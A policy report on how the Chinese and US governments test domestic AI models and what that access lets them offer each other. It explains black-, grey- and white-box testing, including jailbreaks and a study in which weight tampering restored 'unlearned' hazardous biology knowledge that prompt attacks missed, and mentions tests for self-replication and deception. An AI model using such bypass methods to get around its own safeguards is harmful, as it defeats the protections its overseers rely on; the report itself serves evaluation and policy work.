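# What China and the United States can see of their own AI models, and what that lets them offer or demand from each other

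## Kinds of access to a model, and the argument from home to abroad

The governments of China and the United States each have ways to examine AI models built by companies under their jurisdiction. China requires the developer of a public generative AI service to file documents with a regulator and pass a security assessment. The United States relies on voluntary agreements that let federal agencies test developers' models. Domestic access is what a government can see or test of its own developers' models.

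Domestic access also matters for relations between the two states. Either government might want to know whether a model from the other country could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. It might ask to examine the model, or offer access to its own developers' models in exchange. According to what this report calls the baseline argument, a state's domestic access predicts what it can credibly offer a rival or demand from it. Judging that argument requires some understanding of what access to a model involves.

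### What a government tester does

A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Nobody can yet read through them and list what the model can do, so testers find out by experiment.

A tester might want to know whether a model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. The tester gives the model biology questions or laboratory-planning tasks and scores the answers. A low score is only weak evidence that the model can't help, since better prompting might have raised it. So the tester tries to raise the score by rewording the questions, connecting the model to software tools and searching for "jailbreaks", phrasings that get past its training to refuse. Specialists call this elicitation. Officials or executives who must decide about a release need to know how well the model did both before and after elicitation.

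Elicitation takes time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun ones that failed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the American company Anthropic released in 2025.

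### Three depths of access

The common terms for a tester's level of access to a model come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI.

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. If the model in the virus example prints a correct and usable protocol, the tester has shown that the capability exists. Black-box tests also show how the system actually behaves, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives as a reason to treat this access as the minimum for any informative audit. A run of refusals or wrong answers is much weaker evidence because, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out a dangerous answer to an untried prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous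 Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) than particles in the known universe.

With grey-box access, the developer also gives the tester some inside information, such as a version of the model with reduced safeguards, the reasoning traces the model generates before it answers, or technical documents about training and earlier tests. When the public version declines to discuss the virus, a black-box tester may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has been trained to refuse. A good answer from the reduced-safeguard version shows that the model has the knowledge and that only the safeguards keep the public version from sharing it. A bad answer is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, but not proof, because the weights can contain knowledge that ordinary prompting does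 not bring out.

Grey-box testers also depend on the developer to be honest about what it has supplied. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once gave METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An attestation is the company's word, and it lets a tester check far less than the full results would.

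White-box access includes the weights and the computations inside the model, so the tester can alter the model as well as question it. Che and colleagues measured what that adds, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose weights its developer, Meta, had published. They used eight different methods to train copies of the model to forget hazardous biology, then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with the model's internals. On a multiple-choice test of such biology, the original model scored 70%, and the copy that best combined forgetting with general usefulness scored 26%, close to guessing. The most effective prompt attack raised that copy's score only to 28%, so a black-box tester could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised it to 66%. A copy trained with another method scored only 36% after the strongest attack,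 but it had trouble writing fluently. The model is small and by now old, so these results are weak evidence about the knowledge in current systems, but they show how much prompting alone can miss.

White-box tests have limits too. A capability that appears only after tampering matters if someone steals the weights or the developer lets customers retrain the model, but it does not show what an ordinary user gets from the finished product with its filters on. Testers also cannot yet trace a large model's computations thoroughly enough to certify that it lacks a given ability, and Casper and colleagues call scaling up that kind of analysis an open challenge. White-box access also carries the greatest risk of leaks, because a tester who can observe a model's internal signals may be able to reconstruct parts of it. As a compromise, Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in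 which the tester runs whatever analysis is needed through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

Definitions of these categories vary between papers. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" only for partial views of a model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and put documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Charnock and colleagues class access to versions with reduced safeguards and to raw reasoning traces as black-box. The broader sense of "grey-box" used above suits questions about governments better, because it marks the point where officials go from testing a product from outside to receiving things that only the developer can supply.

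### Four things "the government has access" can mean

Someone who remarks that a government has access to its companies' models may have any of these in mind:

- a legal right: a law or contract entitles officials to examine the model;
- access in practice: officials actually do examine models, more or less regularly;
- skill: the officials have the people, computers and methods to learn something from what they receive;
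- freedom to hand on access: nothing prevents them from letting a foreign government use that access or see its results.

In an invented state, Carenia, the law lets the technology ministry demand the weights of any model that a domestic company trains. The ministry has never done so, and it has no computers able to run the weights and no staff who have ever tested a model. Its officials read the same published safety summaries as everyone else, and they know about as much as an attentive member of the public. A diplomat who had read only the clause about weights would rank Carenia among the best-informed governments in the world. The same law makes it a crime to show company secrets to a foreigner.

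Carenia does have a reserve power, meaning that the government can compel access but does not routinely do so. Such a power is useful, but some of the gaps around it would take longer to close than others. A minister could sign the first demand in an afternoon, while recruiting competent testers might take years. The secrecy clause would stay in force until the legislature changed it.

A government can also test models skilfully without a legal right to do so, under agreements that developers sign voluntarily. But a government may lack the necessary skill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of private auditors for AI companies, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise and capacity. Non-disclosure agreements are a standard safeguard when a developer opens its models to outsiders, so an agency that has signed one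 may know a great deal about a model and be unable to tell an ally, let alone a rival.

### The baseline argument

The argument has one set of premises for what a state can offer and another for what it can demand. Both sets have some merit.

For offers:

1. *A state can offer only access that it holds or can obtain.* If no official can get a developer to open its servers, a promise that foreign inspectors will see inside them is worthless.
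2. *The state can hand that access on.* Its officials already receive the documents or sit at the terminal. Forwarding a report, or making room for a foreign colleague, looks like a small further step.
3. *Being willing to look itself, the state is willing to let a rival look.* A government that tests its own developers' models has accepted the cost and the complaints, and has evidently decided that the risks deserve attention. Its rival may well worry about the same risks.
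4. *The rival will believe that the state will keep its offer.* Outsiders can observe a testing office at work, at least in outline. A state that has examined models for years has given some evidence that it can go on doing so, which a state promising to start next year has not.

For demands:

1. *A rival refuses what the asking state cannot return in kind.* Inspection in one direction looks like espionage by consent, and few leaders would care to defend it at home.
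2. *A state cannot return what it does not hold at home.* A return visit is itself an offer. A government that cannot get its own testers into its companies' laboratories can hardly promise to admit foreign ones.

A state cannot offer a rival deeper access to AI models than it has itself, but having access does not mean it will offer any. Predicting what it will offer also requires knowing whether the access can be extended across a border, whether the government is willing to share it, and whether the rival would believe the promise. Two states with identical domestic access could differ on all three.

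The words "or can obtain" also matter because they include reserve powers, so Carenia's unused statute might predict as much as an office with a hundred experienced testers. Without those words the prediction is more specific, but a single offer based on newly acquired access would refute it.

The premise about belief faces a further difficulty, because the proof a rival could get is limited. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies by four levels of assurance. At the lower levels auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception by it. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors in any country were then unable to give a rival proof that excluded such deception, so the premise is plausible only if rivals will accept less than certainty.

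### Two older ideas behind the argument

Much of the reasoning comes from two works on international bargaining, neither of which concerns AI. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a national leader as negotiating at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and one with parties, agencies and interest groups at home. A deal has to be acceptable at both. Putnam used "ratification" for any domestic decision a deal needs to take effect, with or without a vote, and "win-set" for the range of deals that would pass. A government whose deal fails at home breaks its word without meaning to, which he called involuntary defection. One of his examples is a debtor country whose labour unions withhold cooperation from an austerity programme that the government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. An AI developer that could refuse to open its servers would be in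 much the same position as those unions, and this is the best reason to think that domestic access affects what a state can promise.

Putnam's theory gives less support to the premises about demands. A negotiator with a small win-set can truthfully say that a concession would never pass at home, and may get a better deal as a result. A state with little control over its developers might therefore demand access from a rival while saying it cannot offer as much in return. But if win-sets shrink so far that they no longer overlap, the talks fail. Putnam adds that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less credible than diplomats from a democracy when they cite domestic obstacles.

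Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states mostly keep their treaties, even with little enforcement, because most treaties ask for only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. They called the size of this departure the depth of cooperation. In their simple model of two countries that start with 100% tariffs, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the tariff cuts get deeper. With the values they chose, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

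Some of the arms control cases that Downs and colleagues discuss fit the pattern better than others. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Later treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic warheads went much further. Downs and colleagues hesitated to call these treaties deep, because the Soviet system that would have provided the baseline for comparison no longer existed.

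On this reasoning, a government that already tests its developers' models should find it easy to promise to keep testing them, because it gives up little by doing so. But giving a rival access to those models may be a large change even for a government that has tested them for years. The theory therefore gives stronger support to a pact in which each side tests its own models than to one in which each side opens them to the other.

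There is also evidence that talks can change what governments do at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil. Putnam concluded that neither government would probably have acted on that scale or schedule without the summit, and that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy. If AI negotiations worked the same way, a state might gain new access to its own developers' models because a rival had asked for it. Its access when talks began would then be a poor guide to what it could offer by the end.

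## What the Chinese state sees of a generative model

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a language model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot. It must deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, and the CAC's provincial office. The company must complete two filings, which Chinese regulators call *beian*. For each, it submits documents and waits for official acceptance. During the second, officials also try the chatbot.

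The main legal text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued together with six other agencies. Three of its articles matter most for domestic access:

- Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public fall outside.
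- Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers have to carry out a security assessment under the relevant state provisions, and file their algorithms under rules that date from 2022.
- Article 19 lets the responsible departments inspect services. Providers have to cooperate and, on request, explain the sources, size and types of their training data, their annotation rules (the instructions for the people who label training examples) and the workings of their algorithms. They also have to give the necessary technical and data support. The inspectors must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

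No regulation defines "public opinion properties". According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), the filing duty in practice covers all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and the interfaces through which outside programmers use a model.

Article 2 leaves a large gap. If only the Hangzhou company's own engineers use its best model, the company does not have to file it, and the CAC may not hear of it until a version is nearly ready for release. Someone could steal the weights, or an employee could misuse the model, well before then.

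### The first filing

Algorithm filing is older than the chatbot boom. It began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos or products a user sees next. Article 24 of those rules gives a provider ten working days from the start of its service to report its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, takes the deadline as a sign that the drafters had a simple record in mind, which companies would complete after launch. (Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the system.)

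In January 2023 a second set of rules extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", a category that largely overlaps with generative AI. Both the companies that run a service and those that supply its underlying technology must file, as 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI regulation for the law firm Han Kun. One model can therefore have two filings. Baidu has filed ERNIE once as a service for consumers and once as technical support for business clients.

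Pi and colleagues list what a company submits. The Hangzhou firm names its legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm. It describes its data sources, the model's architecture, the algorithm's logic and its measures against risk. It also reports every way users can reach the chatbot, its number of monthly active users and its protections for young people. The CAC provides self-assessment templates for seven categories of algorithm, two of which are for generative AI. If any of the information changes, the company has ten working days to update it.

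The procedure runs entirely online, and Pi and colleagues describe the review as a procedural check. By the end, the state knows who operates the model, what it is for and how the company says it works, but no official has yet had to enter a prompt into the model.

### The second filing

For a public chatbot, the authorities then ask for more. The lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024 described a second, much harder procedure alongside the first, usually called large-model filing. The company submits five attachments:

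- a security self-assessment, which goes further into data and model security than the first one;
- the model's service agreement;
- the rules its annotators follow;
- its list of blocked keywords;
- the questions it used to test the model.

The company also opens test accounts for the provincial CAC office, so that officials can question the model before the public can. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and resubmits it. This can go on for several rounds and may take some companies a long time. One lawyer remarked that a company cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and try again.

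Accounts conflict on who does the testing. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices run their own tests, and others that they only forward the documents to the national CAC. Practice may differ between provinces. Some lawyers also said that the CAC had passed the testing to outside agencies, which Bit Wise could not identify. These interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing.

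Scholars have disagreed about whether the system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported lawyers' observations that many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, much as a licensing authority would. Bit Wise describes two parallel procedures, which explains most of the disagreement. The first filing is largely a formality, while the second can keep a product off the market. Pi and colleagues add that a company that skips the process risks a blocked launch, a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. Some app stores refuse new apps that lack a filing number.

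Because officials can withhold acceptance, they also have the time that outside testers often lack. A CAC office can keep a developer waiting until it has asked all its questions, though it may not use that time for difficult tests.

The legal basis for this is weak. Article 17 requires an assessment and an algorithm filing, but it does not mention test accounts or repeated rounds of adjustment. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline part of the procedure. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Article 19 gives officials a stronger legal basis for demanding cooperation, but it covers inspecting services, not approving them.

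This is the opposite of Carenia, the invented state with a strong statute and no inspectors. A foreign diplomat who read only the Chinese legal texts would underestimate what officials get to see. But because the practice has so little law behind it, the CAC could relax it without asking any legislature. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering full review only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline large-model filing and lower its cost to companies.

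### The test that companies set themselves

The company has to test the model itself before any official logs in. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, set out the procedure in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document usually called TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China adopted most of its content in a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which came into force on 1 November 2025.

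Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern political and public order, such as inciting subversion of the state, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as breaches of copyright or trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate answers and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

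The Hangzhou company first checks its training data. It samples each source before and after collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then checks a sample of the whole collection by hand and a larger sample with software.

Next it writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and counts the acceptable answers to a sample of them. Two more sets, each with at least 500 questions, test refusals. The model should refuse the questions in one set and answer those in the other, which must cover China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, among other subjects. A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China.

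The numbers stayed the same in 2025, but many of them lost status:

| Requirement | Threshold | TC260-003 (2024) | 2025 national standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of keyword list | at least 10,000 | recommended | reference annex |
| Size of main question bank | at least 2,000 | recommended | reference annex |
| Acceptable answers, in a sample of at least 1,000 questions | at least 90% | required | main text |
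| Refusals of questions the model should refuse, in a sample of at least 300 | at least 95% | required | reference annex |
| Refusals of questions it should answer, in a sample of at least 300 | at most 5% | required | reference annex |
| Acceptable training data, in at least 4,000 items checked by hand | at least 96% | required | reference annex |
| Acceptable training data, in at least 10% of the data checked by software | at least 98% | required | reference annex |

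Neither document is binding law. The 2025 text is a "recommended" national standard, but Pi and colleagues say it now serves as the benchmark for large-model filing. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. The company advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* by Bit Wise.

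When the draft national standard appeared, Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found the most significant changes in the section on model security. TC260-003 had required providers who build on another company's model to use only one that the authorities had on file. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, while some lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it did enough further training of its own. The 2025 standard has no such clause. A company may now build on a base model that the CAC has never examined, although officials can still test the finished product.

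The 2025 standard also adds a requirement that companies regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. An assessor who follows the annex reviews the company's technical plans and records of these inspections but does not inspect the model.

TC260-003 lets a provider do its own security assessment or hire an outside agency. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially every developer did its own. At least three people in positions of responsibility, including the company's legal representative, must sign an in-house report, which makes them answerable for false statements. But their signatures don't show officials what is in the training data. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing cited by Bit Wise argued that companies could train on forbidden data and conceal it.

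### Grey-box access, without the weights

Test accounts alone would give the CAC black-box access. Combined with the self-assessment, the description of the architecture and the annotation rules, they amount to grey-box access. This access is modest because the documented procedure does not include a version of the model with reduced safeguards.

The standards require the company to count acceptable answers using what the model itself produces, before any keyword filter or other processing. The count therefore measures the model's own behaviour rather than the quality of the filter. But the model is still tested with its refusal training in place, so the Hangzhou model passes even if it contains the knowledge to make a dangerous virus, as long as it has been trained to decline such questions.

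Pi and colleagues' inventory of the required documents and Bit Wise's interviews don't show any developer giving the CAC a model's weights, and the two technical standards don't require it. A description of a model's architecture gives an official some idea of its design, but the official can't run the model from it. Without the weights, a regulator also can't run tampering tests like those of Che and colleagues.

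This evidence covers only the filing system, not every contact between a Chinese company and its government. An official might argue that the "necessary" technical support in Article 19 includes access to a company's servers, and China's intelligence and data laws could compel companies to provide more. No source described here records an agency using any of these powers to obtain a model's weights.

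DeepSeek published the weights of the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, and other leading Chinese developers have published theirs. Chinese and American government laboratories can both download such models and examine them however they like. Publication therefore gives the Chinese state white-box access, but its only advantage over the United States is in the period before release.

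### How much the CAC can check

Pi and colleagues compared China's algorithm register with the British government's public record of the algorithms it uses. For China, they read 17 official documents, including the self-assessment templates and the manual for the filing website, and analysed the entries the CAC publishes. The CAC releases these in batches of downloadable Word files and offers no way to search across them. Each entry gives only basic details, such as the company, the product, its purpose and its filing number. The CAC does not publish the technical submissions it receives.

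By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. About 67% were generative AI services, and another 20% were generative systems supplied as technical support to other businesses. Three quarters of the organisations had registered only one algorithm, while Tencent had registered the most, with 33. These entries come from the first, easier filing, so they don't show that officials tested 5,822 models. Some local governments also pay companies to register, which gives firms a reason to file whether or not the state learns much from it. Shenzhen has offered up to a million yuan for each algorithm.

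DeepSeek's record shows that a single entry can reveal little. The company had two entries, the first from June 2024, seven months before the launch that drew worldwide attention. The authorities already had the company on file by then, but the June entry does not show that anyone had examined the model released the following January.

The list of completed large-model filings is shorter. It had 190 entries in August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that it reached 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. Local offices had also registered 435 applications that use an already filed model. The CAC added 48 services for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 72 for March and April,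 according to the Digital Policy Alert entry on its May notice. That brought the total to 868 services by the end of April, with 530 registered applications.

The published lists include only models that completed the filing. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had done so. Regulators had not necessarily rejected the others. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

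In 2025 the system completed more than eight large-model filings a week on average, and each could involve several rounds of testing. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. They infer this from public documents, and could not observe how officials check a filing or how many people do it. The lawyer's remark about the CAC's backlog also supports their doubt, as does the design of the procedure, which leaves nearly all the measurement to the companies.

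Officials may see still less of later versions. Under the 2025 standard, a company is to assess its model in-house after every "important" update, but Bit Wise noted that the draft gave little guidance on what counts as important. A developer may change its model many times in a year. According to Bit Wise, regulators stay in touch with developers after launch, much as they do with social media platforms. This contact may keep the CAC well informed about what a chatbot says, but it is less reliable for learning what each new version can do.

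### What the tests are for

The standards weight the question bank toward political and discrimination risks. They call for at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in these two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14, so 850 of the minimum 1,130 questions concern politics and discrimination. The keyword list and the questions that a model should refuse need to cover only the same two groups. The insiders interviewed for Bit Wise agreed that the authorities also put content control first in their own tests, although the CAC has published nothing about what those tests contain.

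Some of the 31 risks could cover catastrophic misuse. A company could write a question about nerve gas under "promotion of terrorism" or "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another". But neither standard requires such questions, and the scoring is poorly suited to them. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model that gave a harmful answer to all 20 on one of the minor risks would lose only one percentage point, and the pass mark is 90%. An average is a reasonable measure of how often a chatbot embarrasses the authorities, but when a capability could kill many people, one correct answer may matter more than the other 1,999.

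The standard also does little to draw out what a model can do. Under the standard, a refusal is often the right answer, whereas a tester trying to elicit a capability would look for a way past it. Bit Wise noted that the draft did not require red teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave. The final text mentions a bank of questions that can provoke risky output, but only as an example of a measure developers might adopt during training. A separate standard on machine-learning security deals with hostile inputs.

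In 2024 the committee's TC260-003 went further. It told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned the use of AI to write malware or to create biological or chemical weapons. The draft and final versions of the national standard both omitted this passage, but Chinese regulators lost no source of information because it had set no tests or thresholds for these risks.

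AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, guidance that Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 under the CAC's direction, also discusses loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommends precautions, but a company can launch a chatbot without passing a test for these dangers.

The newer binding rules still do not require a separate examination for frontier models. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state in general terms to monitoring and assessing AI risks, but do not prescribe a test. The main new regulation of 2026 in the survey by 解 and colleagues covers AI services that imitate human personalities. Pi and colleagues observe that the CAC's December 2025 draft of this regulation again relied on registration.

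### Capability tests outside the filing system

Institutions close to the Chinese state run tests for severe risks. The best documented come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute that also helped draft TC260-003. In July 2025 its researchers published results for Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattack, biology and chemistry, self-replication and strategic deception. They found that no model crossed the "red lines" they had set for intolerable risk, but in biology and chemistry they could not rule out that most of the models had passed a lower warning level. Developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones, so the results are better evidence of the laboratory's ability to test models than of the risk from current ones.

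The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs its own safety benchmarks. It also helps lead an industry alliance through which 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, including a promise to red-team their models. Both institutes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which introduced itself in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

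China therefore has people who can look for dangerous capabilities, and the CAC has a procedure that lets officials examine chatbots before release. But neither the Interim Measures nor the 2025 standard requires companies to give Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT a model before launch, or requires the CAC to wait for their results. Some of the outside agencies that lawyers mentioned to Bit Wise may be such institutes, but their names are not public. Shanghai AI Laboratory's published tests used models that were already available, many of them with open weights, so a foreign laboratory could have run the same tests at the same time.

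## What American agencies see, and on what terms

No federal law requires an American company to show a new AI model to the government before releasing it. Several leading developers do so anyway, under voluntary agreements with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2026 an executive order added a second route for models with strong hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's agency for electronic spying and code security, decides which models qualify for it.

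A hypothetical company in Seattle has just trained its most capable model. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, so the company wants to let a few banks and power companies use it to repair their systems before releasing it to the public. Federal testing is voluntary, and the company decides to take part.

### From two agreements to five

An AI company starts by signing an agreement with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and covered joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements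 to both companies.

A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the two companies' memoranda as not legally binding, so they gave the government access in practice but no legal right to it. If the Seattle company signed a similar memorandum and then withheld a model, CAISI could protest but probably could not get a court order.

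The agreements outlasted the administration that made them. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the institute's creation but kept the institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. It took its present name in autumn 2026, after the president renamed AI "super intelligence", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported.

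In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these built on earlier partnerships, and the renegotiated terms reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. Five developers therefore have known agreements. Neither NIST announcement mentions Meta, which also builds frontier models.

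Presidents of both parties have chosen to test models this way, which suggests the practice could survive another change of government. But officials rewrote the terms without a vote in Congress, and a later administration could rewrite them again or let them lapse.

NIST made several of the 2026 terms public:

- CAISSI can evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research.
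- Developers "frequently" give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Evaluators from other agencies may take part. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that CAISSI convenes.
- Testing can take place in classified environments, where the testers may use secret material.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. If all the evaluations came after the first memoranda, CAISI was finishing about two a month. NIST did not list them, so the total may include tests of models already on the market and repeated tests of the same model.

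NIST's announcements summarise the agreements without reproducing them, and they leave out much that would matter to the Seattle company:

- how long before release it must deliver a model, and how long the testers may keep it;
- whether it may refuse to supply a version with reduced safeguards;
- what happens if the testers find something alarming (NIST mentions "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that they can only advise);
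- who else may see the results, including foreign governments;
- how either side can end the arrangement.

Nor did the original memoranda provide for public transparency about the tests, as Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

### What the developer hands over

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the American and British institutes in September 2025. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company listed what it had given to both:

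- versions of its models at several levels of protection, from none at all to the full set of safeguards;
- prototypes of new safeguards, before they went into use;
- internal documents, including details of how the safeguards were built, known weaknesses and the exact rules on forbidden content;
- live scores from its classifiers, the separate programs that judge whether a conversation is dangerous.

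Testers can compare the unprotected version with the fully protected one to measure how much of a model's ability the safeguards keep from ordinary customers.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives less detail about the American centre's access than about the British institute's. OpenAI had worked with CAISI for more than a year to evaluate its models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and other national security fields. The centre got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and kept testing it after launch. The privileges OpenAI lists for the British institute include "helpful-only" models with some guardrails removed, unreleased safeguard prototypes, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the company's safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off certain protections for the British testers on request.

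CAISI may have received the same things without OpenAI mentioning it, since the two institutes were working on different projects. But on the published record, a foreign government's testers saw more of OpenAI's biological safeguards than American testers did. OpenAI gave them that access directly, so an ally may be able to see more of a developer's models than the developer's own government can.

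Both accounts come from companies with an interest in looking cooperative, and both predate the renegotiated agreements. NIST supports them on one point, crediting CAISI's research and evaluations with concrete security improvements at both companies. This is evidence that the centre had skilled testers in 2025, which an agreement alone would not show.

The documented access is grey-box, and Anthropic gave generous access of this kind. Neither company listed the weights among what it handed over, and NIST's announcements do not mention them.

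NIST has not explained how much access officials have when they test models on classified networks. These networks are usually cut off from the internet, so a tester there can't send questions to a developer's ordinary servers. Someone may have to install a copy of the model, including its weights, inside the secure network. Officials might then be able to open the copy and run tampering tests like those of Che and colleagues, or they might only be able to type in prompts.

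### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, to selected partners before any wider release, so that they could strengthen their defences. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The administration was already considering tests before release. An early draft of its executive order would have made them mandatory, and under a later draft the government would have asked for 90 days of access.

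President Trump signed a milder version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the government's own cyber defences, but section 3 deals with new models. It put Treasury, Defense (through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber defence agency, CISA) in charge of the system and gave them 60 days to set it up. They had to consult NIST's director, among other officials, but the order does not mention CAISI. Four weeks earlier, NIST had announced that CAISI would be industry's primary point of contact in government for testing.

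Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the White House science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the Seattle company has no guarantee of learning how its model scored.

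The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological virus, but was mediocre at hacking, would fall outside section 3. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreement with the developer.

Under section 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government to decide whether a model "under development" qualifies. The Seattle company could go to the NSA before it finishes training its model. But the company has to approach the NSA, because the order gives the agency no right to obtain an unreleased model in order to measure it.

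Under section 3(b)(ii), if the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The period counts back from that planned release, not from the public launch. If the Seattle company's banks are due to receive the model on 1 September, the government's access under this clause starts on 2 August at the earliest.

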